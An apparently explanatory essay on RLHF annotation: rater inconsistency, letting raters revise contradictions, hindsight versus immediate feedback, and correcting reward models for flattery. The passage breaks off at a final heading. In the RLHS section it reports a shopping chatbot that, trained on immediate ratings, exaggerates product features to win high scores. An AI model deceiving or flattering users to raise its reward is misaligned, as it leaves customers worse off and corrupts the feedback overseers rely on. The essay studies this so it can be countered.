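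The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the team judged that in four of those pairs the two requests differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one request describes cruelty to a cat much more graphically than the other. According to the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction the team considered correct.

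The three pairs that the team judged equivalent in meaning give better evidence. People rated the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Another of these pairs was a question, worded two ways, about how to look for weaknesses in an app. The average harm ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so an experiment that showed each wording to different people would have found almost no effect. But 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart.

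### The 44 conflicts over identical exchanges

Within PRISM, the team then kept only pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in the remaining 44 pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The team classified each pair by asking, among other things, whether the reply was clearly good or bad and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

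| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the rater has no real preference) | 25 (57%) | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (formed on the spot from whatever stands out) | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or careless reading) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
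| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 pairs because the scores conflicted, so the 57% applies only to conflicts, not to all ratings, as they acknowledge. Their classification also depends partly on the subject matter. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reasonable preference about such exchanges.

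PRISM's design allows other explanations. At the start of a conversation, people saw replies from up to four models together, so an ordinary greeting might score well beside three poor replies and badly beside three livelier ones. In later turns, they rated two replies from the same model, which can be identical when they are short. Some of the 44 pairs may therefore have appeared on a single screen, with no delay between the ratings. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's scores.

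Planned repeats would avoid most of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with 15–20 repeats for each annotator and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This many repeats per annotator is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. If an annotator agrees with herself 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

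### Inconsistent raters and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters reach different verdicts from consistent ones. For this they used another definition of inconsistency, based on how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

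A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. In PluriHarms, the half of raters with higher ratios scored requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, inconsistent raters should not be more lenient than consistent ones.

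But the ratio does not compare repeated answers. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who judges each request by its severity, not its topic, would have a ratio near 1 and could be placed in the inconsistent half. A rater who condemns every request about self-harm, including requests for safety advice, would look consistent. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore come from people who draw careful distinctions.

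Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the correct figure seems to be 11.3%. In the simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and took the majority view, using a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). These add up to 18.6%, but only the first comparison removes the inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

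A simpler explanation for the conflicting ratings is that raters were not paying attention. The team replies that conflicts persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that the conflicts vary with wording and content. Inattention still explains some cases, as their own category of measurement artefacts implies.

Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters, for example by adding a noise parameter for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a rating with no opinion behind it, but improve the question if the rating depends on its wording. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. Their evidence that errors do lean this way depends on the theme ratio, so it is weaker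 than their evidence that one person can give the same words very different scores.

### Letting people settle their own contradictions

When two answers conflict, the developer still doesn't know which one to use. Economists have put that question to the people who gave the answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had 110 participants, mostly students, work through three stages:

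1. Participants looked at six axioms, the basic rules of consistent choice in decision theory. One says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with real prizes, many of which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them.
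3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85% of participants adopted each rule, but they broke the rules about as often as people who had not adopted them. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person corrects it after seeing the conflict.

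Participants might have changed their choices because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. To check for this, the researchers mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 10% of participants adopted these opposites, and those who did were more likely to drop them later than to change their choices to fit. The revision screen used neutral wording and did not suggest which answer to change.

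These safeguards worked less well online. A shorter version with 500 participants tested one rule, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third prize to a coin toss between B and that same prize.

| Response to a conflict | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
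| Opposite rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online participants who had adopted a rule were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. People who scored below average on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did both about equally often. Some revisions may therefore reflect deference to whatever rule is on the screen. This matters for AI feedback because paid annotators often come from similar online pools.

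In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investment in several ways. For example, a 25% chance might appear as a single step or as two steps with a 50% chance each. When a student's choices differed between versions, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students could then change one choice, both or neither.

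As a safeguard, students also reviewed pairs that were already consistent, which made up about half of the total. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so they were clearly not changing answers just because they had been asked to look again. But seeing two different answers side by side may itself suggest that they should match, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that their method cannot completely remove this pressure. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, similarly describes existing revision experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching".

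By the end of the second session, students committed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%. The researchers estimated that random error in the choices fell by 70% after revision, but found no clear change in how much risk students took on average.

Reconsidering failed to reduce only one kind of inconsistency. Students sometimes chose differently when the screen also showed events that could have happened but had not. They may have felt that those events mattered. Revision can therefore show a developer whether the rater herself thinks a feature of the screen should affect her answer, which single votes cannot show. If raters repeatedly stood by such a difference, the developer would have reason to stop treating that feature as a frame.

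On the café screen, revision could reveal what people who follow defaults prefer. Suppose all the raters vote under both defaults, some time apart, and 25 in every 100 keep the tick both times. The developer shows those 25 their two votes. Say 5 then settle on the flattering reply, 10 on the plain one and 10 change nothing (these numbers are invented). Support for flattery among all raters then lies between 45% and 55%, compared with 40% to 65% earlier. The 10 who change nothing may be indifferent or tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of tiredness, particularly in a version of their experiment with more conflicts to review. Participants in that version left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

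A rater who hastily chooses the flattering response under both defaults never contradicts herself, so this procedure would miss her. The developer could first ask her whether a compliment should decide which advice is better. If she says no, the developer could show her the same two pieces of advice twice, with the compliment attached to a different one each time. If she picks the complimentary version both times, her choices contradict her answer, and she can decide how to resolve that.

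### Asking once the outcome is known

Asking again after a long time does not help if people still judge on the spot. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after their original ratings. The participants talked with several versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation within minutes of having it. They preferred the versions trained on PRISM ratings to a generic one, although that training had made the chatbot more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

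Another approach is to wait for the consequences of a reply, not just for time to pass. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping chatbot that has access to each product's features, which the customer can learn only by asking. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

In a simplified example, a television that meets her needs is worth 1 to her and one that doesn't is worth −1. If the chance that it meets them is q, buying it is worth

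q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Suppose the true chance is 40%, but the chatbot convinces her that it is 90%. She expects the purchase to be worth 0.8 and rates the chatbot highly, although the purchase is worth −0.2 on average. If the chatbot had answered honestly, she would have avoided this loss by not buying. Ratings given straight after the conversation therefore reward the exaggeration.

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome before collecting feedback. A language model plays the customer, talks with the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation then shows whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the language model uses that result to judge the chatbot. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggeration cannot improve it. For comparison, they trained another version of the chatbot on judgments made before the outcome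 was known. They trained both versions on a language model's feedback, not human ratings.

The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 online participants. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, then asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

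| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

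However, hindsight training had little effect on sycophancy. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the chatbot scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback. The training dealt with false claims about products, and a reply can be flattering without making any false claims.

### New facts or more thought

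The ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 because customers had learned that the chatbot had lied about the resolution. They could not have discovered this by thinking longer before giving their first rating, so the fall doesn't show that the immediate ratings were impulsive.

The study's other group also rated their chatbot twice, and their average barely moved, from 3.69 to 3.71. Being asked again does not seem to lower ratings by itself, so bad news about the purchase probably caused most of the fall. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so any change in their ratings would help isolate the effect of being asked again. But they are an imperfect control group, because people who decide not to buy may have trusted the chatbot less from the start.

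In the café example, the plain reply already contains the warning about the fifth month. A rater who missed it could find it by reading more carefully, so a changed vote would reflect more thought. Neither reply includes the number of customers the café will attract. If she changes her vote after learning that number, she is responding to information she could not have had before. A single outcome can also mislead her, since a badly planned café may succeed by luck and make the flattering reply look like good advice. Showing her the results of many similar cafés would reduce that problem.

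A developer could separate these causes by having everyone vote once and then randomly assigning them to vote again under different conditions.

| When raters vote again | What they see | What could change their votes |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Both replies | Noise and a second reading |
| At once | Both replies and the likely outcome | The same, plus new facts |
| The next day | Both replies | The same as for an immediate repeat, plus time to think |
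| The next day | Both replies and the likely outcome | All of these |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for flattery is 58% when raters vote again immediately, 50% when they vote again the next day, and 35% when they vote again immediately after being told the likely outcome. The delay then lowers support by 8 points and the information lowers it by 23. The group that gets both the delay and the information would show whether the two effects overlap. A developer who compared only that group's first and second votes could not tell how much of the change came from thinking and how much from the information.

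The first vote may also affect the second, because people like to appear consistent or remember what they clicked. To check for this, the developer can have another random group see the replies on the first day but vote only on the second, like the raters who had to wait before giving a first answer. If 50% of the people voting a second time choose the flattering reply, compared with 42% of this new group, the first vote is making some raters keep a choice they would otherwise have changed.

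## Whether the slower answer should count for more

Suppose again that 60% of the café raters choose the flattering reply within ten seconds and 40% choose it after a minute. The developer has ruled out dropouts, forgetting and new information, so she knows that time to think changed the votes. She still has to decide which votes should train the chatbot, because the two sets would push it in opposite directions.

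Notation from Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, helps explain why another experiment can't make this decision for her. They write D for the choice a person makes, and D* for the choice she would make if she had all the information available at the time and had thought it through. Her error is

ε = D − D*

Code a vote for flattery as 1 and a vote for the plain reply as 0, and average over all the raters. The developer observes D under two time rules but never observes D*, which cancels when she compares them:

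D(quick) − D(slow) = ε(quick) − ε(slow) = 0.20

The slow votes may be right and the quick votes may overstate support for flattery by 20 points. The quick votes may instead be right and the slow votes 20 points too low, or the quick votes may be 10 points too high and the slow votes 10 points too low. Testing another waiting time would only add votes whose error is also unknown. To choose among these possibilities, the developer needs a premise about whose judgment has authority and how that person must have formed it.

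Common practice already relies on assumptions about how people err. According to Ludwig and colleagues, typical recommender systems are built on the assumption that people's errors average out. A developer who trains on raw votes assumes the same, while someone who designs a nudge assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. A developer who always prefers the slower vote makes a similar assumption about haste.

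### Discarding only proven mistakes

One response is to stop guessing at D* and work with choices alone. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defends a rule of this kind, developed with the economist Antonio Rangel. A later restatement by Bernheim has two steps:

1. Discard the choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options.
2. Among the remaining choices, count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

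If the remaining choices conflict, the rule gives a range. Someone who values an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another gains between $3 and $5 from owning it.

Bernheim's example of a misunderstanding is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. The pedestrian had enough information to know that traffic comes from the right, but acted on a false belief about the road and would have waited with a correct one. Regret alone does not prove a mistake, because people can feel differently afterwards without having misunderstood anything.

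Suppose 100 café raters each vote twice, once in ten seconds and once after a minute. 40 choose flattery both times, 40 choose the plain reply both times, and 20 switch from flattery to the plain reply. The rule does not determine which vote to count for those 20. Suppose the developer also asked, under the same time limits, by which month the café would have to cover its costs. If 12 of the 20 got this wrong in the quick round and right in the slow one, she can discard their quick votes. Support for flattery then lies between 40% and 48%, so the plain reply wins, with a reward 0.08 to 0.41 higher. If only 5 had made that mistake, the range would be 40% to 55%, and the rule would not determine a winner. The developer should ask the other 80 raters the same question, since people can misread a reply both times.

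This rule gives slow answers no special status, and a rater who understood both replies and simply enjoyed the praise has made no mistake. Many economists treat present bias as an error and judge people by their long-run plans. Bernheim objects that one could just as well say that people over-intellectualise when they plan, and that the dying tend to regret having worked too hard. Bernheim makes an exception for addiction, where there is evidence that drugs disrupt how the brain learns to predict rewards.

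Bernheim also describes an experiment showing that a change in the expected direction isn't always an improvement. Researchers taught people about compound interest and compared how they valued equivalent investments, one described simply and the other in terms of compounding. The lesson improved people's understanding and moved their valuations in the direction that would correct a common error. But their decisions were no better overall, because they had responded to the lesson's motivational parts and applied them indiscriminately. A warning about flattery could likewise move votes toward plain replies without helping raters tell good encouragement from bad.

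### Judging by what people would choose on reflection

Ludwig and colleagues prefer to aim at D* itself. They call it "reflective equilibrium", borrowing the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgments. They define it by the choice a person ends up with, not the process that led to it, so even a ten-second vote can meet the standard.

One argument is that people make mistakes but also want different things. After employees in one savings programme discussed their finances with an adviser, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to wait for their next pay rise, and 16% declined to raise them. Good advice did not lead everyone to the same choice. A developer who followed this approach would help each rater reach her own considered answer, whether or not she ended up preferring the plain reply.

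Such an answer is hard to recognise. Ludwig and colleagues suggest, as an imperfect test, showing a small random sample of people new framings and suggestions. Those who have reached reflective equilibrium should change their choices less. But as with defaults, a stable answer can still be impulsive, and people may also stick to an answer merely out of stubbornness.

Whether we call an answer a decision error depends on what we already believe about good decisions. In a classic study, 85% of students said they would spend the last of a research budget on a plane even though a rival already had a better one. Most refused to spend the same amount when they weren't told of any earlier spending. The two results conflict, but they don't show which answer is wrong. We call the first one an error because we already accept that past spending should not affect the decision.

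In *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, Nagaraj (2025) shares the goal but doubts that reflection is enough. A person may endorse a choice after careful thought and regret it decades later. Ludwig and colleagues exclude this case by definition, because D* uses only the information available at the time. Nagaraj also warns that an AI system meant to help people reflect may flatter them, or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking for themselves. Either could happen if a developer had a chatbot explain the two replies to raters before they vote.

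Nagaraj also simulated the proposal with two AI agents choosing between a practical car and a luxury car. The biased agent chose better after a prompt to reflect on its values than after a general nudge toward practicality. But Nagaraj had designed that agent so that the luxury car went against its reflective preference, whereas a developer does not know a real rater's reflective preference.

### Whether people respect delayed decisions more

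Perhaps most people already think that a decision deserves more respect if the person has had time to consider it. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested a version of this idea with 2,702 Americans. Each of them could cap how many of 25 boxes another person was allowed to open. Each box was worth $20, but one, placed at random, would wipe out all the winnings if opened. Some participants learned that the other person would decide at once, and others that the person would have a day to think.

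The rule-makers expected the delay to change behaviour, predicting that the average person would open 12.2 boxes when deciding at once and 11.1 after a day. Of all the rule-makers, 57% thought the average person would open too many. Yet the average caps were almost the same, at 17.4 boxes without the delay and 17.7 with it. Grossmann could rule out an effect as large as 1.5 boxes, and the data were about 12 times more probable if the delay had no effect than if it had one. Another group of rule-makers could impose the delay themselves; 38.7% did, and their caps were no looser than those of the rest of the group.

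So people expected thinking time to improve decisions, by their own standards, but did not allow more freedom because of it. However, a cap mostly restrains the most reckless people, while the prediction was about the average person, so someone could respect considered choices and still want a safeguard against extreme ones. The task was also an unemotional calculation about money, and each rule-maker had only a small chance of affecting a real person. Even a clear result would have shown only what the public thinks about delay, and the developer would still have to decide whether public opinion should settle the matter.

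### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many attempts to recover error-free preferences rest on a model of a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They reject this model, objecting that economists assume the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology.

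In an experiment with coffee mugs, the median student who had just received a mug wanted at least $7.12 to give it up, while the median student choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you already own the mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another study, office workers chose a free snack for the following week, and those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy ones. Hunger today is a poor basis for choosing next week's snack, but it doesn't follow that the healthy snack is the correct choice.

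Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell identical electricity, a customer who pays more than necessary has made one, because price alone determines which option is better, whatever the customer's tastes. A rater who prefers a reply with the wrong drug dose makes the same kind of mistake, but one who wavers between warmth and frankness is more like the students with the mugs, because that choice depends on taste.

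*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for error-free preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine which preferences to keep. A rater who alternates between warm-hearted and hard-headed judgments could become coherent by always favouring encouragement or always favouring criticism. The revision experiments described earlier let participants resolve their own conflicts, which assumes that their later decisions have authority over their earlier ones.

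*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* makes such assumptions explicit by describing the competing approaches as sets of axioms. It finds that the approaches differ mainly in the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some assume that what is good for a person does not depend on context, while others assume that the consumer is sovereign.

A more radical possibility is that raters have no settled preference until somebody asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences on the spot, and that their answers depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. They conclude that asking for a preference helps to form it. Bernheim similarly doubts that people already have a complete ranking, and thinks they weigh the different parts of their experience only when a choice or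 question requires it. In that case, raters construct one preference for the ten-second vote and another for the one-minute vote, and there may be no D* behind either.

Some answers are still more useful than others. Bernheim argues that an analyst should rely on judgments that people formed for the same purpose as the analysis. When a planner has to choose for someone, that person's own choices are a better guide than her answers to a happiness survey. By the same reasoning, a user's choice of advice she is about to act on is more relevant than an annotator's score for advice meant for a stranger.

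### When giving reasons makes the answer worse

Thinking about a choice can also lead people away from answers they would be happy with. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who had not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Evaluating many attributes also made people distinguish less sharply between the options, which is a risk for developers who use long rating forms.

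Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, since nobody is wrong to enjoy a jam that experts dislike. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this problem and measured people's later satisfaction with their choices instead. They showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures of animals. About half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home.

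In the group that wrote about their careers, 95% took one of the two paintings, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons. When the researchers phoned about 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters (p = 0.02). The two groups had liked their chosen posters equally at the time, so a satisfaction question at the end of the session would not have revealed the difference.

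Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if something else caused their first reaction. The new preference fades over the following weeks, and the old one returns. The study was small, and only eight of the women who gave reasons chose a humorous poster. Among the women who chose a painting, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied than those who didn't, so switching to a different kind of poster can't explain the whole difference in satisfaction.

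On the café screen, a rater can easily write that the plain reply checks the sums, but may find it harder to explain why an encouraging sentence helped. Asking for written reasons could therefore favour the plain reply even among raters whom encouragement would help more. People who know the subject well may be less prone to this effect. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot.

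Wilson and colleagues agree that people often find reasons for what they already feel. Some raters may instead use a delay to work out which answer makes them look good. Bernheim reports early results from pilot surveys in which few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, although such ratings were common for earlier times in their lives. People also predicted that, after a misfortune, they would report being happier than they felt. An annotator who knows that a supervisor will read her reasons may similarly choose the plain reply because it makes her look serious.

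The poster study counts against reflection only if satisfaction a few weeks later is the right standard. It does not prove that first reactions deserve more weight in general.

### What votes and satisfaction scores leave out

A vote may involve no mistake and survive reflection, yet still be a poor guide to what would make a user better off. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) trace this to feelings about choosing itself. For example, a woman splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty about keeping it all. She would be happiest if somebody else gave her all the money, but if she asked for that, she would feel responsible again, so none of her choices can reveal that she would prefer this outcome.

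To state the problem formally, let U(X, x) be her well-being when she picks option x from the set X. Now add any amount W(X) that depends only on which options she has:

U(X, x) + W(X)

Her choice from each set stays the same, because W(X) raises or lowers every option in that set equally. Her choices therefore can't reveal W(X), or whether she is better off with one set than with another.

This matters on a rating screen because a rater chooses between two replies, while an ordinary user usually receives one. A rater might vote for the plain reply because choosing the flattering one would feel vain, yet feel no embarrassment if a chatbot simply encouraged her. Thinking longer may make choosing flattery feel more vain without changing how she would respond to encouragement in ordinary use.

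Bernheim and colleagues found an effect of this kind in an online experiment on dividing money between two people. They estimated that participants were better off with any given division when a computer picked it than when the participants picked it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions, so participants' own choices overstated how much they gained from equality.

Asking people how satisfied they are does not solve the problem. In the same experiment, other feelings helped to predict choices even after the researchers accounted for reported happiness and satisfaction. The researchers propose asking people what they expect to feel under each option, then using their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters. A developer could ask raters how encouraged, embarrassed or worried each reply would leave them. But the weight given to each feeling would still come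 from raters' choices, so the developer would have to decide whether to use quick or slow ones.

### Jokes, tone and comfort

Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgments helps identify ratings for which a first reaction may be enough. A direct judgment is about something the person values for its own sake, while an indirect judgment is about a means to an end and can be mistaken if the person misunderstands the option's consequences.

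Rating a joke is close to a direct judgment, because a joke is meant to amuse and the rater knows at once whether it did. If she spends a minute analysing it, she may rate how clever it is instead. Whether it is cruel is a separate question, and she may notice that only after she has laughed.

Tone also affects users through their immediate reactions, but they encounter it repeatedly. An exclamation mark may please a user in the first message and annoy her by the fiftieth. A developer would learn more from quick ratings spread over several weeks than from one careful rating of a single message.

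Comfort is a more mixed case. Someone who has just had bad news can say whether a reply made her feel better, and asking her to justify the feeling may spoil it. But a reply can soothe her by telling her something false or by discouraging her from calling a friend, so her first reaction is good evidence that she felt relief but not of what happens next. The café advice is even harder to judge directly, since its value depends mostly on how the plan turns out.

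### What the rating is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, they apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time to check. Under the evidence model, they provide information about a fact or the views of a community. Under the authority model, they are a representative group with some right to decide how the system should behave.

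OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured labellers who agreed with them. In that case, the better rating speed is whichever reproduces the developer's judgments more accurately, which she can check by comparing quick and slow votes with her own answers.

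Coyne recommends different models for different questions. The last column below adds what each model implies about speed, which Coyne does not discuss.

| Question about a reply | Recommended model | Answers to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone right? | Extension, perhaps with evidence of customers' tastes | Those closest to the developer's view, or customers' ordinary reactions |
| Is it offensive? | Evidence of community standards | Those that best reflect how a representative group reacts |
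| Is the medication dose correct? | Evidence of a fact | Those that are more often right |
| Should the chatbot take a stance on a disputed election? | Authority | Those that a representative group reaches by a fair procedure |

The medication question is the easiest, because the developer can test quick and slow raters on doses that pharmacists have already checked. The test can show which answers to use, but only because everyone accepts that the aim is to find the correct dose. The election question has no answer key. Time to deliberate may make the group's decision more legitimate, as it does for a jury, but if the developer drops everyone who votes quickly, the group may no longer be representative, which is what gave it authority.

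Coyne considers a mixture of extension and authority inconsistent, because a company cannot give the public a say and then remove the people who disagree with it. If a company tries several waiting times, keeps the one that produces the votes it likes and announces that users prefer frank chatbots on reflection, it is presenting its own judgment as the public's. Coyne warns that this kind of misdescription can make responsibility for harm appear to shift from the developer to the raters.

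Raters may also interpret unclear instructions differently. If raters are asked only which reply is better, one may choose the reply she enjoyed, another the one the company seems to want, and a third the one most people would find useful. A delay gives them more time to think, but they would still be judging the replies by different standards.

Coyne therefore recommends separate ratings for separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and method of combining answers. For the café replies, the developer could ask users how encouraging each reply felt at first reading, and ask people who have run small businesses to check the financial advice with no time limit. When the more encouraging reply gives the worse advice, somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne notes that this decision, too, could rest with the developer, people with relevant evidence or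 representatives of the public.

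## Turning the estimates into a training signal

The default and effort methods estimate what share of a group prefers the flattering reply. A reward model, however, learns from individual votes on pairs of replies, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that large projects typically show each comparison only once. One vote isn't enough to estimate that share. The methods also don't identify which raters follow the default, so a developer can't delete the impulsive votes and train on the rest.

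### What the running example implies for the reward

In the running example, when raters have to use a menu to move the tick, the flattering reply gets 40% or 65% of the votes, depending on which reply starts with the tick. A developer who randomised the tick's starting position and then ignored it would train on the average, 52.5%. When moving the tick takes a single click, the flattering reply gets 45% or 50%.

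| Whose preference | Share for flattery | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Menu, all votes pooled | 52.5% | +0.10 |
| Menu, frame-consistent raters | 53.3% | +0.13 |
| Single click, frame-consistent raters | 47.4% | −0.11 |
| Single click, all raters | 45% to 50% | −0.20 to 0 |

A reward based on the pooled menu votes would favor flattery, while one based on the single-click votes would give it nothing or a small penalty. The votes are Goldin and Reck's hypothetical figures, and the last row depends on the four assumptions of their method: frame separability, frame exogeneity, the consistency principle and frame monotonicity. With 1,000 raters per screen, each end of the range has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the data couldn't rule out a small majority for flattery.

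Training needs one number, so the developer has to guess what the last 5% of raters want. Of the 75% who are consistent even with the menu, 53% prefer flattery. Of the 20% who become consistent only with the single click, 25% do. If that trend is linear, about 18% of the last group prefer it. Overall, 46% of raters would then prefer flattery, which gives a reward difference of about −0.17. Goldin and Reck also describe a version based on normal distributions, which gives almost the same answer here.

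Differences this small can still matter. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting far from its starting point. If β is the weight on that penalty, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

e^(reward difference / β)

With β = 0.1, a difference of +0.10 multiplies those odds by 2.7, and a difference of −0.20 divides them by about 7.

### Correcting a whole class of pairs

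A developer could pool all the pairs in which exactly one reply flatters the user and estimate a single correction for them. In the example, the raw votes give +0.10 and the estimate is −0.17, so the developer would subtract 0.27 from the reward of every flattering reply. A flattering reply that 75% of raters chose would keep a lead of 0.83, equivalent to 70% of the vote, so the correction reverses the preference only when the vote was close. This approach assumes that defaults distort the votes by the same amount in all these pairs, which may be wrong because a compliment that distracts one user from a savings problem may be what a nervous beginner needs.

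The developer also has to choose the classes. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extracted features that predict votes from several public datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, which annotators in two other datasets disliked, so a correction estimated on one group of raters may not suit another. Visitors to Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. When the team relabelled the harmful Arena examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. Changing the labels on one class of pairs can therefore change a model's behaviour, but the team relabelled these examples because they were harmful, and had no evidence that the voters would have changed their minds.

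Correcting the labels may not be enough, because a reward model can exaggerate a mild pattern in them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or excessive agreement, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). For excessive agreement, people chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

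The team then trained the reward models further on artificial pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little or no loss in scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A developer with a group estimate could adapt this technique. If flattery always loses, training pushes its reward down without limit. With an estimate of 46%, the developer would instead create pairs in which flattery wins 46% of the time.

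### Weighting individual votes

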